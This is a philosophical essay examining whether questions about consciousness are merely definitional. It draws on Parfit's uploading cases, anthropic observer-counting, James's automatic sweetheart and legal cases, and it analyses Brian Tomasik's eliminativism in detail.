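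*Or, why do we care if a system is conscious?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a doctor who has to choose which of two patients stays on scarce life support. The choice seems straightforward when only one of them passes a future "test for consciousness", an improved version of the command-following test. A test can distinguish two patients only if they differ in some measurable way. If the doctor already knew about that difference, calling one patient "conscious" would not help her predict how either would fare, though it might affect which of them she thought she ought to save.

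### Whether an uploaded copy would be you

The philosopher Derek Parfit, in *The Unimportance of Identity*, describes a machine that destroys a traveller's body while recording the state of every cell. It sends the information to Mars, where another machine builds a perfect copy. The copy seems to remember the traveller's life up to the moment he pressed the button. Some people think this is just a fast way to travel, and others think the traveller has made a terrible mistake. Uploading a mind raises the same problem, and because the copy would run on a computer, people can also ask whether it would be conscious at all.

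Parfit (1987) discusses a range of cases in which surgeons replace some of a person's cells with exact duplicates. If they replace half the cells, or nine-tenths, will the patient who wakes up be the same person, or someone else who is just like them? A reductionist, who thinks that a person's existence consists in facts about a body and a series of connected mental events, would call this an "empty question". In *Experiences, Subjects, and Conceptual Schemes*, Parfit (1999) describes such questions as having no answer and as concerning different descriptions rather than different possibilities. They are therefore close to what this report calls definitional questions.

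Suppose Owen is old and ill, has no family, and can spend his savings either on uploading his mind to a computer or on a last trip round the world. He wants the upload only if he will wake up in the computer, and otherwise he wants the trip. He knows exactly what the computer will do, including that it will talk and plan as he does. If the reductionist is right, Owen has nothing more to find out, but he still has to choose, and the choice may well trouble him.

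Owen's values involve a disputed word, "I". He wants to go on living, which is a matter of self-interest rather than of what he owes anyone. The upload is therefore a counterexample to the idea that definitional questions matter only through ethics. Step 5 concerns only the word "conscious", but Owen could raise the same difficulty with that word. If he were sure that the copy would be him but wanted it only if it would be conscious, he would again have a non-moral reason to ask whether it counts as conscious.

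Owen could try to restate his wish without the word "I". Perhaps he wants someone to finish his book on tides, or to remember his mother. The upload would do both, and he could stop worrying whether it would be him. Or perhaps he wants this body to keep breathing, in which case he should take the trip. If neither restatement satisfies him, he probably believes in some further fact about who wakes up, so he doesn't regard the question as definitional.

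### Counting observers

Anthropic reasoning (inference from one's own existence as an observer) is a harder case for the argument because how we define consciousness seems to change a prediction.

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, they create one human. If it lands tails, they create one human and nine computer programs, which lead quite different lives and could never mistake themselves for people. You know all this, and you find that you are the human. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

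Under a well-known rule called the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were picked at random from all the observers who exist. If the programs count as observers, you had only a one-in-ten chance of being the human after tails, but were certain to be the human after heads. The probability of heads is then 1 / (1 + 1/10), or about 91%. If the programs don't count, you were certain to be the human either way, and the probability is 50%. So two people who agree about everything the programs do, but disagree about whether to call them observers, would offer very different odds that the coin landed heads.

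A rival rule, the self-indication assumption, also weights each possibility by the number of observers it contains. If the programs count, tails gets ten times the weight, which cancels the one-in-ten chance of being the human, so the answer is 50% whether they count or not. But the answer again depends on whether the programs count if they are nine copies of you, with your memories and the same view out of the window, so that you can't tell whether you are one of them. The self-indication assumption then gives tails a probability of 10/11, or about 91%, if the copies count as observers, and 50% if they don't.

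A bet clarifies this second version. Suppose everyone with your memories and your view can buy a ticket that pays a dollar if the coin landed tails. Since the copies think exactly as you do, you all buy or all refuse. If you care only about the human's winnings, the ticket is worth up to 50 cents. If you care equally about everyone's, it is worth up to 91 cents, because tails would bring ten prizes and heads only one loss. These prices match the two probabilities. Someone who says the copies count as observers will therefore place the same bets as someone who says their winnings matter, so the question of who counts becomes one about what the bettor values.

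Caring about the programs doesn't help in the first version, because only the human is betting. If a casino ran that game repeatedly, the coin would land heads about half the time, whatever anyone called the programs. Someone who paid 90 cents for a ticket worth a dollar on heads would lose about 40 cents a game on average. Defenders of the self-sampling assumption can reply that their rule also gives close to even odds over a long series of games, and gives 91% only if the game happens once. But then they are letting a definition settle the odds in exactly the case where nobody can check them.

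If people may apply the word "observer" to the programs or not as they like, the word can't be a good guide to how a coin landed. So anyone who uses the self-sampling assumption must either hold that there is a fact about which things are observers or choose the comparison group in some other way. Step 4 therefore holds only for people whose rules for forming beliefs, as well as their values, leave out the disputed word.

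### James's automatic sweetheart

William James, who told the story of the man and the squirrel, once defended a principle much like the one behind step 4. He said in a lecture that "God" and "matter" could count as synonyms as long as nobody could derive different future consequences from them. He noticed a flaw right after the lecture and later explained it with an example he called the "automatic sweetheart".

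James imagined a body without a soul that nobody could tell apart from a living woman. She laughs, talks, blushes and nurses her lover when he is ill, as tactfully as if she had a soul. James thought that no one would regard her as fully equivalent to a living woman, because people crave inward sympathy, recognition and love, and value kind treatment mainly as a sign of these. He thought most people want a God for a similar reason, since matter could not inwardly recognise them or judge them with sympathy, even if it could do every outward thing that God does.

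James put the craving down to egoism, and it certainly isn't a moral concern for the sweetheart. The lover may treat her perfectly well but be disappointed on his own behalf, because he wanted someone to love him. Troy Jollimore's *This Endless Space* raises a similar worry about romances between people and computers. He thinks such a relationship could be pleasant and satisfying and still lack some of what people most want from love, even if the human partner never realised it. James's example has become less fanciful. Hauskeller's *Automatic Sweethearts for Transhumanists* (2017) starts from some futurists' belief that within a few decades engineers will be able to build robots that do everything people expect of a human lover.

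Whether the lover's question is definitional depends on what the sweetheart is like inside. A machine might behave just like a woman but by different means. Perhaps nothing in it keeps track of the lover as a particular person, or would change if a stranger took his place. He could discover this by examining how it works, and be hurt by it, without using the word "conscious". If he is asking about a soul, as James was, he also thinks he is asking about a fact.

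But suppose the sweetheart is a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a woman who loves him, and the lover still wonders whether she feels anything. An eliminativist would say that he already knows everything there is to know about her. If he accepts this and still wants to know whether she is "really" conscious before he marries her, his want refers to the word and isn't moral, so step 5 fails on its own terms. He might also think about how she remembers and worries about him, and come to feel that he has all the love he was hoping for.

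The example also shows that "what would happen" in steps 2 and 3 must include any facts that nobody will ever observe. The lover cares about what is going on inside his sweetheart even if it never makes a difference he can notice, so two answers that lead to the same observations could still differ in a way that matters to him. The argument works only if the rival answers agree on all the facts. James's original principle required agreement only about future consequences, which is why the sweetheart was a problem for it.

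### Words in laws

Laws give people another reason to care about definitions. Suppose a town fines anyone who boils a conscious animal alive. Someone who boils crabs then has to think about what "conscious" means, even if they don't care about crabs at all, because they could lose money.

But Owen needs to know how a judge will read the law. This is a fact about the judge, and a lawyer who had studied earlier cases could help him predict it. He and Ruth might agree that the court will fine him and still disagree about whether the crab is conscious. Owen's question is factual, like the question of who wins Chalmers's squirrel prize, and he asks it out of self-interest.

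The judge, by contrast, has to decide how to apply the word. In 1976 the New Jersey Supreme Court considered the case of Karen Ann Quinlan, whom doctors had diagnosed as being in a vegetative state. Her parents wanted the hospital to disconnect her ventilator, and the county prosecutor threatened to bring homicide charges. As Hawkins recounts, the neurologist Fred Plum testified that Quinlan had lost her "cognitive sapient" state, and this gave the court its moral grounds for granting the family's request.

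Whether Quinlan could still think or recognise anyone was a factual question. Plum could not discover by examining her what the court should do about a patient who had lost those abilities. If everyone had agreed on her condition and argued only about whether to call it consciousness, the judges would have had to ask what the law was meant to protect. They might have chosen one reading over another for moral reasons or for consistency with earlier rulings. In either case they would have been choosing a rule with predictable effects on patients and hospitals, as scientists do when they adopt a useful category.

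### Ethics or values

Step 5 is false as stated. Owen wants to survive and James's lover wants someone to love him, and neither is a moral desire. "Only through ethics" should therefore read "only through what we value".

This change makes little difference to Tomasik's position. On Reducing Suffering, he describes his concern about suffering as one of many ways he happens to care how particles move, alongside his enjoyment of ice cream and his wish to sleep when he is tired. The only difference he claims is that he ranks it far above the rest. Because he sees moral concern and ordinary wants as the same sort of thing, he can say about both the crab and the upload that people have to decide what they care about. The change matters more to someone who thinks that moral duties bind people whatever they want. Such a person can say that Owen would be making a mistake if he ignored the crab, but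 will find it harder to say so if he took the trip instead of the upload.

Every question matters for action only through what someone values, so the conclusion may look empty when worded this way. Definitional questions are different because they matter only to someone who cares whether a particular word applies. A person on a bridge who wants to stay dry has reason to care whether it will hold, and needs no opinion about the word "hold". People can often stop caring whether a word applies and keep the concern that made them care about it. If Owen decided that he had been worried about the two minutes of thrashing all along, he would no longer need the clairvoyant's answer about whether the crab was conscious, but he would still want to know whether the stunner worked.

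## Tomasik's eliminativism

Tomasik argues that the question about the crab matters only through ethics. He starts from the premise that Ruth and Owen have no fact left to find out, and he defends that premise with his eliminativism. He was not always an eliminativist. He writes on Reducing Suffering that from 2007 to early 2009 he thought there was a real gap between what brains do and what people experience. Before he studied the subject in depth, he would have been about 95% sure that another person could feel pain, 90% sure about a cat, 70% sure about a fish, and less sure about an insect. He assumed that each creature either was or wasn't conscious, as a matter of objective fact.

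His friend Carl Shulman argued with him about this in many long conversations, and in the autumn of 2009 Tomasik suddenly saw what Shulman meant. He compares it to the moment when a student sees how to solve a maths problem. Philosophical arguments had convinced him, but he says the view only sank in after he read some neuroscience.

Tomasik still had doubts, and in *My Confusions about the Hard Problem of Consciousness* (2014) he says he sometimes lies awake asking himself what subjective experience is. He writes out an argument between two sides of himself, which he calls Reductionism and Intuition. Reductionism says that feelings don't exist "out there" and that brains attribute them to things. Intuition asks why attributing them feels like anything. They end up agreeing that an experience can be vivid even if consciousness has no sharp boundary, just as ice clearly differs from water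 although nobody can say exactly where one becomes the other.

Tomasik wrote that dialogue in July 2014. Within about a month he had also written an essay in which he attributes consciousness to every physical process and another in which he proposes to stop using the word. He thinks both essays describe the same world.

### Replacing the word

The second essay, *The Eliminativist Approach to Consciousness* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2014), is the main statement of Tomasik's view. In its milder form, Tomasik's view is that "consciousness" is a poor concept for describing minds, and that people should replace it with descriptions of what particular systems do. It doesn't deny that people are conscious. This milder form is close to what Irvine and Sprevak call discourse eliminativism, except that Tomasik wants people to think this way about ethics as well as science.

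Tomasik objects that the word "consciousness" can refer to many distinctions at once. He cites the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who called consciousness a "suitcase" into which people have packed many different things. Tomasik suggests that, for humans, "globally available" could often replace it. The term describes information that reaches the parts of the brain responsible for high-level thought, speech, action and memory.

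On his website Reducing Suffering, Tomasik gives a longer example of such a description, a 24-step story about someone who buys a map, drops a tack while hanging it up, and steps on the tack three days later. Nerve endings in the foot fire, signals travel to the brain, and sensory networks classify them as damage. This classification spreads through much of the brain. The person connects the damage with their own foot, shouts "Ouch", stores a memory and pulls out the tack.

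Supporters of global workspace theory, which identifies consciousness with brain-wide broadcasting of information, would say the pain became conscious at step 14. Those who think consciousness requires a thought about one's own experience might choose step 15, and someone who thinks it requires speech would choose step 17. They could all accept the whole list, though, and Tomasik finds no point in it where the nervous system stops doing its ordinary work and does something magical. A realist might reply that the feeling begins at one of these steps and nobody knows which. The list shows how much people can say about pain without the word "conscious", but it can't show that this description is complete.

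To get used to such descriptions, Tomasik recommends switching from the "phenomenal stance", a term he takes from Philip Robbins and Anthony Jack, to what Dennett calls the "physical stance". Ruth takes the phenomenal stance when she looks at the crab and wonders what it feels. Reducing Suffering describes phenomenal consciousness as something people attribute to physical systems when they look at them this way. In the physical stance, she would picture ions flowing and cells passing signals. She would then see an insect and a human as comparable to a toy car and a racing car, which differ enormously in size and ability but share some features. Tomasik also suggests practising on oneself, and reports that it soon feels less weird. People can get used to a false picture too, so this growing ease is weak evidence for eliminativism, and he offers the switch mainly as an exercise.

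The physical stance changes how Tomasik reads research on animals. He discusses a 2014 review by Sneddon and colleagues that tabulates the evidence for pain in different groups of animals. They concluded that many animals can have pain-like states, though nobody can be completely certain about any species. In a piece published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, Tomasik objects that the abilities in the table are part of what "pain" means, not clues to some further thing. He therefore thinks biologists should describe what insects can do and how their nervous systems work, instead of answering yes or no to "do insects feel pain?"

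He does allow for one kind of uncertainty. Much of what matters about suffering happens deep inside a brain, where it is hard to inspect, and an animal's behaviour is evidence about that processing. Someone who had only watched the crab from outside could sensibly wonder whether it was in pain, but Ruth and Owen already know about the processing, so they don't have this uncertainty.

### "We're not conscious but only think we are"

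In a later version of *The Eliminativist Approach to Consciousness*, Tomasik (2015) went further. He thought it might be clearest to drop the word "consciousness" altogether, and more helpful to say that we're not conscious but only think we are. He compared qualia (felt qualities, such as the hurt of a burn) to a folder icon on a computer screen. There is no little folder inside the computer, and the icon stands for something much more complicated on the hard drive. Likewise, he said, when someone looks at a scene, their brain gives them the impression that they are having a special kind of experience, but all that is happening is complex processing.

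By January 2018 Tomasik had changed the example from seeing a scene to feeling pain, a bolder choice for someone whose main aim is to reduce suffering. He had also added the claim that humans are zombies.

Whether this contradicts the milder version depends on what "conscious" means. Tomasik thinks that people are conscious if the word refers to functions such as global availability, but that nobody is if it refers to qualia as Chalmers understands them, which are something more than any function. He rejected that sort of qualia in the milder version too, and mostly changed his mind about how to explain his view. He had found that people who accepted reductionism often slipped back into dualism without noticing, and he hoped that a blunt denial would shock them out of it.

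In the 2018 revision on the Center on Long-Term Risk's website, Tomasik compares eliminativism to training wheels, which are useful until a person can be a reductionist without them. His denial of consciousness is therefore meant to be temporary, whereas people who deny that something exists, such as demons, don't usually plan to start talking about it again later.

### Three vocabularies for one view

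Tomasik says he has described consciousness in three main ways. As a reductionist, he says it consists of certain algorithms, which physical processes perform to varying degrees. As an eliminativist, he proposes dropping the concept. As a panpsychist, he says every computation has its own kind of consciousness. He thinks these positions differ mainly in their words and imagery.

Tomasik compares these views to three attitudes to *élan vital*, a force that some people once thought made things alive. One could say that the force is just the set of properties that define life, drop the idea as imprecise, or say that everything is slightly alive, since atoms also respond to their surroundings. Three people who took these attitudes would have no reason to disagree about the result of any biology experiment.

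Tomasik can cite Chalmers, who rejects the first two positions and calls the difference between them terminological. But this remark doesn't cover panpsychism, which Chalmers counts as a type-F view.

Tomasik can include panpsychism in his eliminativism only because his version of it claims so little. In *Flavors of Computation Are Flavors of Consciousness* (2014), he uses "computation" for any lawlike change from one set of conditions to another, so every physical process is a computation. If consciousness is intrinsic to computation, a rock rolling down a hill has some consciousness. He calls this way of thinking "spiritual poetry". In another essay, on the website Reducing Suffering, he says that the idea of "mind stuff" in all matter is "kind of empty" and compares it to "pantableism", the view that all matter is intrinsically a table.

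Chalmers's method of banning the disputed word works well here. A reductionist might say that the rock has no consciousness worth mentioning, an eliminativist might say that nothing is conscious, and Tomasik, when he writes as a panpsychist, might say that the rock has a faint and alien kind of consciousness. If they stop using the word "consciousness", they all agree about how the rock's atoms moved, and none of them thinks that this description leaves anything out.

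The philosopher Philip Goff compares physics to a black-and-white outline, which experience colours in. *Russellian monism, the same as illusionism?* (2022), a blog post about an interview with Noam Chomsky, asks whether illusionists and panpsychists disagree only about words, as Chomsky seemed to suggest. Illusionists and Tomasik may disagree only about words, but illusionists and Goff also disagree about whether there is any colour.

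Tomasik accepts that the choice of words can have practical effects, because it may change what people care about. In a 2016 conversation published by Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser told him that a system must have certain features, interacting in the right way, to be conscious at all. Tomasik thought that each feature adds something and that everything fits the concept of consciousness to some degree. He believed they disagreed only about where to draw the line around a concept. But someone who thinks that only conscious things matter might care about bacteria under Tomasik's definition and ignore them under Muehlhauser's.

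### The argument from belief

Tomasik says that the easiest way to understand eliminativism may be to ask why people believe they are conscious. This was how he began to accept it himself in 2009. The version he had published by 2018 on the website of the Center on Long-Term Risk goes roughly like this:

1. Ruth believes that she has qualia. This belief is a state of her brain, and it leads her to say that she has them.
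2. Something in her brain caused the belief. On the usual view, signals came in, her brain processed them in the right way, this gave her qualia, and she correctly concluded that she had them.
3. Now remove the qualia from this story and leave everything else the same. The same neurons fire, and Ruth forms the same belief.
4. So qualia do nothing to explain why she believes in them.
5. The belief is all that anyone needs to explain, so there is no reason to suppose that qualia exist.

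Tomasik draws the usual view as a chain of boxes with a yellow star for the qualia, and then draws the chain again without the star.

Chalmers agrees with much of this. In a 1996 passage that Tomasik quotes, Chalmers says that a physical or functional explanation of his remarks about a purple experience would never have to mention the experience. He adds that his zombie twin would be just as confident of being conscious, and would be wrong. Tomasik asks how anyone who thinks zombies are possible can know that they aren't one.

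In an earlier version of the argument, on Reducing Suffering, Tomasik asks readers to notice the thought that consciousness is more than neural operations, and then to ask which processes in their brains produced that thought. He concludes that those processes are an instance of consciousness. In the later version he concludes that there are no qualia. His reasoning is much the same both times, but he states the conclusion as a reductionist in the earlier version and as an eliminativist in the later one.

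### A brain that passes text messages

Tomasik uses a toy example to explain why a brain would represent itself as having qualia if there are none. In the example, parts of a brain send one another short text messages. The retina sends raw data to the visual cortex, which identifies what is in the image and broadcasts a summary. The summary lists a dog in a park, with a maple tree on the left and a bench on the right. It also contains the entries "image_appears_unified: true" and "whole_image_is_visible_at_once: true".

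The parts that handle thought, speech, memory and action all receive this message. The thought module reads that "image_appears_unified" is set to true and produces the judgment that the visual field is unified. The speech module reports that the whole image is visible at once. This person might write papers about how the brain unifies experience, although a short line of text was enough to produce these responses and no part of the brain had to put a complete picture together. Tomasik compares this to a flip book, in which the characters seem to move although none of them does.

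Tomasik warns that real brains probably work nothing like this. But the example shows how a system could come to believe something about its own experience just because one of its parts represented the experience that way. An entry such as "this_feels_like_something: true" could produce a belief in qualia in the same way.

Tomasik put the entry in the example himself, so the example doesn't explain why a visual cortex would send it. On Reducing Suffering, he recommends Richard Loosemore's suggestion. When people think about what a chair is, the concept activates others, such as "legs", "seat" and "sitting". The concept "red" connects directly to signals from the senses, so there is nothing simpler for it to activate. The machinery that analyses concepts still reports that red is *something*, and people take this to be an extra property that they can't describe. If Loosemore is right, an ordinary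 limit on how brains analyse concepts could make colours seem indescribable. A similar account would have to work for pain to explain Ruth's belief about her burn.

### Whether an illusion needs a subject

Critics often say that consciousness can't be an illusion, because anyone who has an illusion is conscious. If it seems to Ruth that her hand hurts, they argue, there must be someone to whom it seems so. The philosopher John Searle says that for consciousness, "the existence of the appearance is the reality."

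Tomasik asks what Searle would mean by claiming that anyone who consciously thinks they are conscious must be conscious. If "conscious" has the same meaning throughout, the claim is trivially true but doesn't explain what consciousness is. If "consciously" refers to whatever goes on in Ruth's brain and "conscious" refers to Chalmers's qualia, the claim could be false. Reducing Suffering compares this to consciously thinking that you are an elephant, which doesn't make you one.

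In the 2018 revision he says more simply that an illusion requires only a false belief or another kind of false representation. He says most philosophers agree that a physical system could have either without being conscious. Representations other than beliefs matter because an illusion can persist after the belief is gone, as when people still see a face in what they know is toast. Similarly, the toy brain could keep broadcasting "image_appears_unified: true" after its thought module had learned to ignore that entry.

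So one can say without contradiction that an unconscious system is under the illusion of being conscious. Ruth can still insist that her burn does more than seem to hurt, in this thin sense of "seem". But she would then be disagreeing with Tomasik about her burn, and would need an argument other than that he has contradicted himself.

### Whether type-B materialists escape

Step 3 assumes that one can remove the qualia and leave every physical event in place, which type-B materialists deny. If the hurt of a burn is a certain pattern of neural firing, removing the hurt also removes the firing, so Ruth doesn't form the belief. Similarly, if a biographer explained how *Huckleberry Finn* came to be written while calling its author only Samuel Clemens, it wouldn't follow that Mark Twain had nothing to do with it.

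Chalmers thinks this gives consciousness a causal role but still leaves it out of the explanation. In a passage quoted in *Why I Am Not a Type-F Monist* (2017), he says that one thing helps explain another only if there is a conceptual connection between them. Someone could follow the whole neural account of Ruth's belief without finding anything that implies she feels pain. Type-B materialists accept this, but they can still reject step 3, because that step is about what would happen if the pain were missing.

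Tomasik also replies that type-B materialism is property dualism in disguise, because its supporters have observed only that pain and certain brain states go together, which a dualist would also expect. Chalmers likewise finds it ad hoc to call the two identical without explaining why. In July 2017 Tomasik added a note to his essay on Reducing Suffering admitting that he had wrongly treated type-B materialists as a single group. Some try to explain why people can't deduce the identity. They say, for example, that brains have separate concepts for neurons and for the feel of pain, and that no reasoning leads from one to the other. Tomasik thinks that David Papineau, who seems to hold a view like this, agrees with him for practical purposes.

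His objection is stronger against people who think that pain depends on what brains are made of. Block, for example, has suggested that the electrochemistry of neurons may be essential to it. Suppose surgeons replaced Ruth's neurons with chips that passed on exactly the same signals. She would still say that her burns hurt. So if pain requires a certain electrochemistry, her saying that her burns hurt is no evidence that she has it.

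Type-F monists have a similar problem. They think experience is the inner nature of physical stuff, so removing it would leave no physical world. Tomasik replies that this still doesn't explain why neurons connect in the complicated patterns that make up a belief in consciousness. If the inner nature of matter caused neurons to form those patterns, it would be part of what physics already describes. If it didn't, it would be a coincidence that the belief was true.

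### When explaining a belief undermines it

Even if qualia play no part in causing Ruth's belief, the belief could be true. A person who calculates that pi begins 3.14159 has a true belief, even though pi doesn't act on anyone's neurons. Tomasik uses this comparison and accepts that sound reasoning could similarly lead people to believe in an explanatory gap. But while anyone can check a calculation of pi line by line, he thinks the arguments for the gap rest on raw intuitions that nobody has managed to break into steps.

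Tomasik thinks he can reasonably believe in something that doesn't affect his brain. In a footnote to the 2017 essay, he says that he believes in regions of space and time that cannot affect him, because the simplest theories that predict what he observes also predict those regions. By the same standard, he would have a reason to believe in qualia if they made his theory of the world simpler.

The argument from belief can therefore be put in terms of probability:

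odds of qualia given the belief = prior odds × P(belief | qualia) / P(belief | no qualia)

If qualia make no difference to what the brain does, as some dualists think, the two probabilities on the right are equal. Ruth's belief then doesn't change the odds, which depend only on how plausible qualia were to begin with. A type-B materialist thinks that someone without qualia would also lack the brain states that cause the belief, so on that view the belief is evidence for qualia.

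Tomasik thinks the prior odds of dualism are very low, because dualists need extra laws to match each brain state with the right experience. He also considers a simpler theory, in which "consciousness dust" settles on some physical processes and makes them conscious. This would add little to physics. But many dualists think one person's experience of red could be like another's experience of green, and dust that is only present or absent couldn't account for that.

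In an exchange on Reducing Suffering, Jonathan Erhardt objected that this kind of reasoning goes too far, because it would be simpler still to suppose that nothing exists and that we are mistaken in thinking otherwise. Tomasik replied that he needs only one mistake, the belief that there is something more to experience than what the brain does. His theory still explains why people can tell red from green or sweet from sour. He argued that someone who denied the physical world would have to explain separate mistakes about chairs, the sun, and so on, and that the list would be about as complicated as physics.

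Erhardt also defended the reasoning behind the hard problem. Erhardt argued that people treat the moon as an additional thing because they can imagine all the facts about the Earth staying the same without it. Scientists have often relied on this kind of reasoning, so Erhardt asked why we should distrust it about consciousness. Tomasik called this a good point. He could have added that people would stop seeing the moon if it vanished, but if qualia have no effects, as some dualists think, people would go on believing in qualia even if they vanished.

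Ruth might reject step 5 instead. She could say that we need to explain the hurt of her burn, not just her belief that it hurts. Tomasik would answer that everything she knows about the hurt comes from processing in her brain, which can go wrong. This shows only that she could be mistaken, so he has to rely on simplicity to conclude that she is.

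## Reading "is it conscious?" as "should we care about it?"

If Tomasik is right, Ruth won't find out whether the crab is conscious by learning more about it, because she already knows all there is to know. She still has to decide whether to stun it. Tomasik suggests that people in her position should read "is it conscious?" as "is it the kind of system we want to care about, and how much?"

On Reducing Suffering, Tomasik starts from a claim he often makes, that minds matter morally if and only if they have conscious emotions. He only wants to know which minds deserve ethical consideration, so he defines "conscious emotion" as "physical operations that I care about morally" instead of taking a meaning for "conscious" from a dictionary or asking philosophers what the word ought to capture. He presents this definition as his own choice and adds that anyone who prefers a different one could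 easily adapt what he says.

### An insect, a rock and a short program

Under this definition, asking whether insects suffer means asking whether their brain processes are similar enough to human suffering that we decide to care about them. Tomasik would begin with the brain processes that accompany suffering in people and other complex animals, try to describe in general terms what is bad about them, then look for the same thing in insects.

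He cares very little about the movements of atoms in a rock. With enough effort, someone could interpret those movements as the steps of a suffering mind, and he says he may care about this slightly, but probably too little to affect any decision. It also isn't clear how he could help the rock, since smashing it might make things better or worse under that strained interpretation.

The program is a few lines of Python that define an organism with a variable called "Pleasure" and set it to the word "infinity". Tomasik says that whether the programmer has created infinite pleasure depends on whether you want to regard the program that way. He doesn't, and he may well give the program no value at all. The word "Pleasure" is only a label, and the computer would do exactly the same things if the programmer renamed the variable "Rainfall".

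Deciding how much to care is harder. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Brian Tomasik, October 6, 2016* (2016), the notes of his discussion with Luke Muehlhauser, Tomasik suggests comparing the number of neurons in insects and humans, or the square roots of those numbers, as a rough guide. A fruit fly has about 100,000 neurons and a person about 86 billion, so one person counts as much as 860,000 flies by the first method and about 930 by the second. More research on flies wouldn't show which method to use. Muehlhauser trusts size less. He wouldn't care about a system that imitated a person by looking up every response in a huge table, even if it went through far more steps than a human brain does.

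### What remains to find out

As in Tomasik's comparison with justice, people who have chosen their criteria can still be wrong about what meets them. If Ruth judges how just a country is by whether its courts treat rich and poor alike, she could learn from court records that she was wrong about that country. Similarly, if she decides whether to care about an animal by whether it keeps track of its injuries, she could learn from an experiment that she was wrong about that animal.

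Facts can also give people reason to reconsider their criteria. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel gives the release of growth hormone as a clear example of something that isn't conscious. Tomasik finds it plausible that the processes controlling hormone release in the human brain are, in some sense, about as sentient as a snail. If so, someone who cares about snails but not about those processes has to find a relevant difference or change their mind about one of them. Tomasik says what we care about is up to us, but people who want to treat similar cases alike will find some answers much harder to defend than others.

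### The suffocating fish

If people stop asking what a creature feels, they need something else to guide their concern. In his essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Tomasik uses the example of a fish flopping on the deck of a boat. People would ordinarily think that if the fish is conscious, it must be suffering terribly. An eliminativist can instead describe what is happening inside it. Aversive sensory signals are spreading through its brain, its fear system has switched on, and stress hormones are flowing through its body. The fish is thinking about how to escape, and its neural connections are changing in ways that will store a powerful memory. Tomasik says he feels almost as much empathy when he reads a list like this as when he imagines the fish's agony.

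But the list goes beyond physical description. Words like "aversive" and "fear" already imply that something bad is happening to the fish, and in his own version Tomasik describes the memory as being of "a terrible experience". A description that mentioned only ions and cell membranes might leave most readers unmoved.

Tomasik thinks that, in principle, a physical description would leave out nothing of ethical importance. Someone with full access to people's brains could tell a waking brain from an unconscious one by its activity. They could also identify the processes that lead people to report how intense their feelings are, then look for similar processes elsewhere. They might even find some in parts of the brain that the person can't report on. The physical view can also correct mistakes. Far more happens inside a fruit fly than inside a blinking doll, even though the doll may look more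 conscious.

Tomasik also warns against relying on this view alone. People who look at brains only as physical objects tend to judge them as they would judge other objects, and to prefer the ones that are beautiful, complex or new to them. Ruth might spare an octopus because its nervous system fascinates her, and boil the crab because she finds crabs dull. Tomasik says such preferences have little to do with ethics. He thinks we have to imagine ourselves in the victim's place to appreciate how awful torture is. He therefore recommends using both the physical and the phenomenal stance, and adjusting our conclusions from each in light of the other.

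### Brain scans of social and physical reasoning

Tomasik takes seriously the worry that eliminativism could make people less compassionate, and he cites brain research by Anthony Jack as a reason for it. Jack, Dawson and colleagues (2012), in *fMRI reveals reciprocal inhibition between social and physical cognitive domains*, scanned 45 students while they solved two types of problem. For the social problems, students read a story or watched a video of two people talking, and then answered a question about what someone in it believed or felt. In one story, a girl called Sue takes sweets from a jar, feels guilty and puts them back, and the students had to say whether her mother knew. For the mechanical problems, they read a puzzle or watched a physics demonstration. In one puzzle, someone driving a snowmobile fires a flare straight up and immediately brakes, and the students had to say whether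 the flare would land in front of the snowmobile. (It would.)

The students had 20 seconds to read or watch and 7 seconds to answer. At other times they looked at a cross on the screen, which gave the researchers a resting level for each part of the brain. Without that resting level, the researchers could have seen that an area was less active during one type of problem than the other, but not whether the problem had suppressed it.

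The social problems raised activity above the resting level in one network of brain areas and lowered it below that level in another. The mechanical problems did the reverse. Both results held for text and video. The researchers also looked at scans of 396 other people at rest. In those scans, activity in one network tended to fall as activity in the other rose, and the areas where this was strongest matched the areas from the experiment almost perfectly. So the opposition between the networks probably wasn't just a product of these particular problems. Difficulty alone didn't explain it either. The students got 82% of the social problems right and only 68% of the mechanical ones, but the difference between the networks remained when the researchers compared the harder social problems with the easier mechanical ones.

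Jack and colleagues suggest that brains keep these two ways of thinking apart because people need to distinguish members of their moral circle from objects that they can manipulate. The experiment didn't test this hypothesis. The social stories combined guilt, emotion and false beliefs, so the researchers couldn't tell which of these suppressed the other network. They didn't ask the students to think about a suffering animal in physical terms, and they didn't measure how much the students cared about Sue. The paper cites an earlier study closer to Tomasik's worry, in which working on maths problems made people give less to charity when they then saw a picture and story of someone in distress.

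Friedman and Jack link the social network to the phenomenal stance and the other network to analytic thinking, including the physical stance. If they are right, Ruth may find it hard to feel for the crab while working out which of its neurons are firing, but she can do one after the other. According to *Antagonistic neural networks underlying differentiated leadership roles*, a paper that defends the same hypothesis, all neurotypical people can use the two networks flexibly. Tomasik says his own compassion has survived, but he was already committed to reducing suffering when he became an eliminativist. He thinks the effect on other people is a question for research.

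### Whether the definition is circular

Most people would say that they care about an animal because it is conscious. If "conscious" meant "has processes that I care about", they would be saying that they care about the animal because they care about it. Tomasik's own principle has the same problem. Under his definition, it means that minds matter morally if and only if they have physical operations that he cares about morally, which doesn't help anyone work out which minds matter.

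Tomasik can answer that the word "conscious" was never his reason for caring about the fish. He cares because of the alarm spreading through its brain, and when he calls the fish conscious, he is reporting a decision he made on those grounds. This removes the circularity, but it also means the definition adds nothing to his reasons. He could drop it, and as an eliminativist he might be happy to.

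The definition has other problems. Suppose Owen says, "The crab is in agony, and I don't care." This is callous but not contradictory, as it would be if "agony" meant a process that Owen cared about. Or suppose he takes a pill that stops him caring about animals. The crab would still be suffering, though the definition implies that it wouldn't. Tomasik could avoid this result by fixing the list of processes in advance, so that "conscious emotion" refers to whatever Owen cares about now, even if he stops caring later. But Ruth and Owen would have different lists, so when she called the crab conscious and he denied it, both could be right, because each would only be saying whether the crab had processes on their own list.

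These objections count against a claim about what "conscious" means. Tomasik also advises asking the moral question directly when there is something to decide. Ruth can follow this advice however she uses the word "conscious", or without using it at all. She asks which of the crab's processes matter to her and how much, and she can give reasons that don't mention her own caring, such as that signals from its injuries override everything else it is trying to do. Owen can follow the advice too, and say that he recognises the crab's agony and has decided to ignore it. A realist would reject even the advice, because realists think there is a fact about whether the crab hurts, and Ruth could get that fact wrong however carefully she decided what to care about.

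### Why these processes?

When a friend told Tomasik that it seemed completely arbitrary to care about some movements of particles and not others, he agreed. He said that he is a machine built to respond to thoughts of suffering by trying to reduce it, and that he couldn't see what else caring could be.

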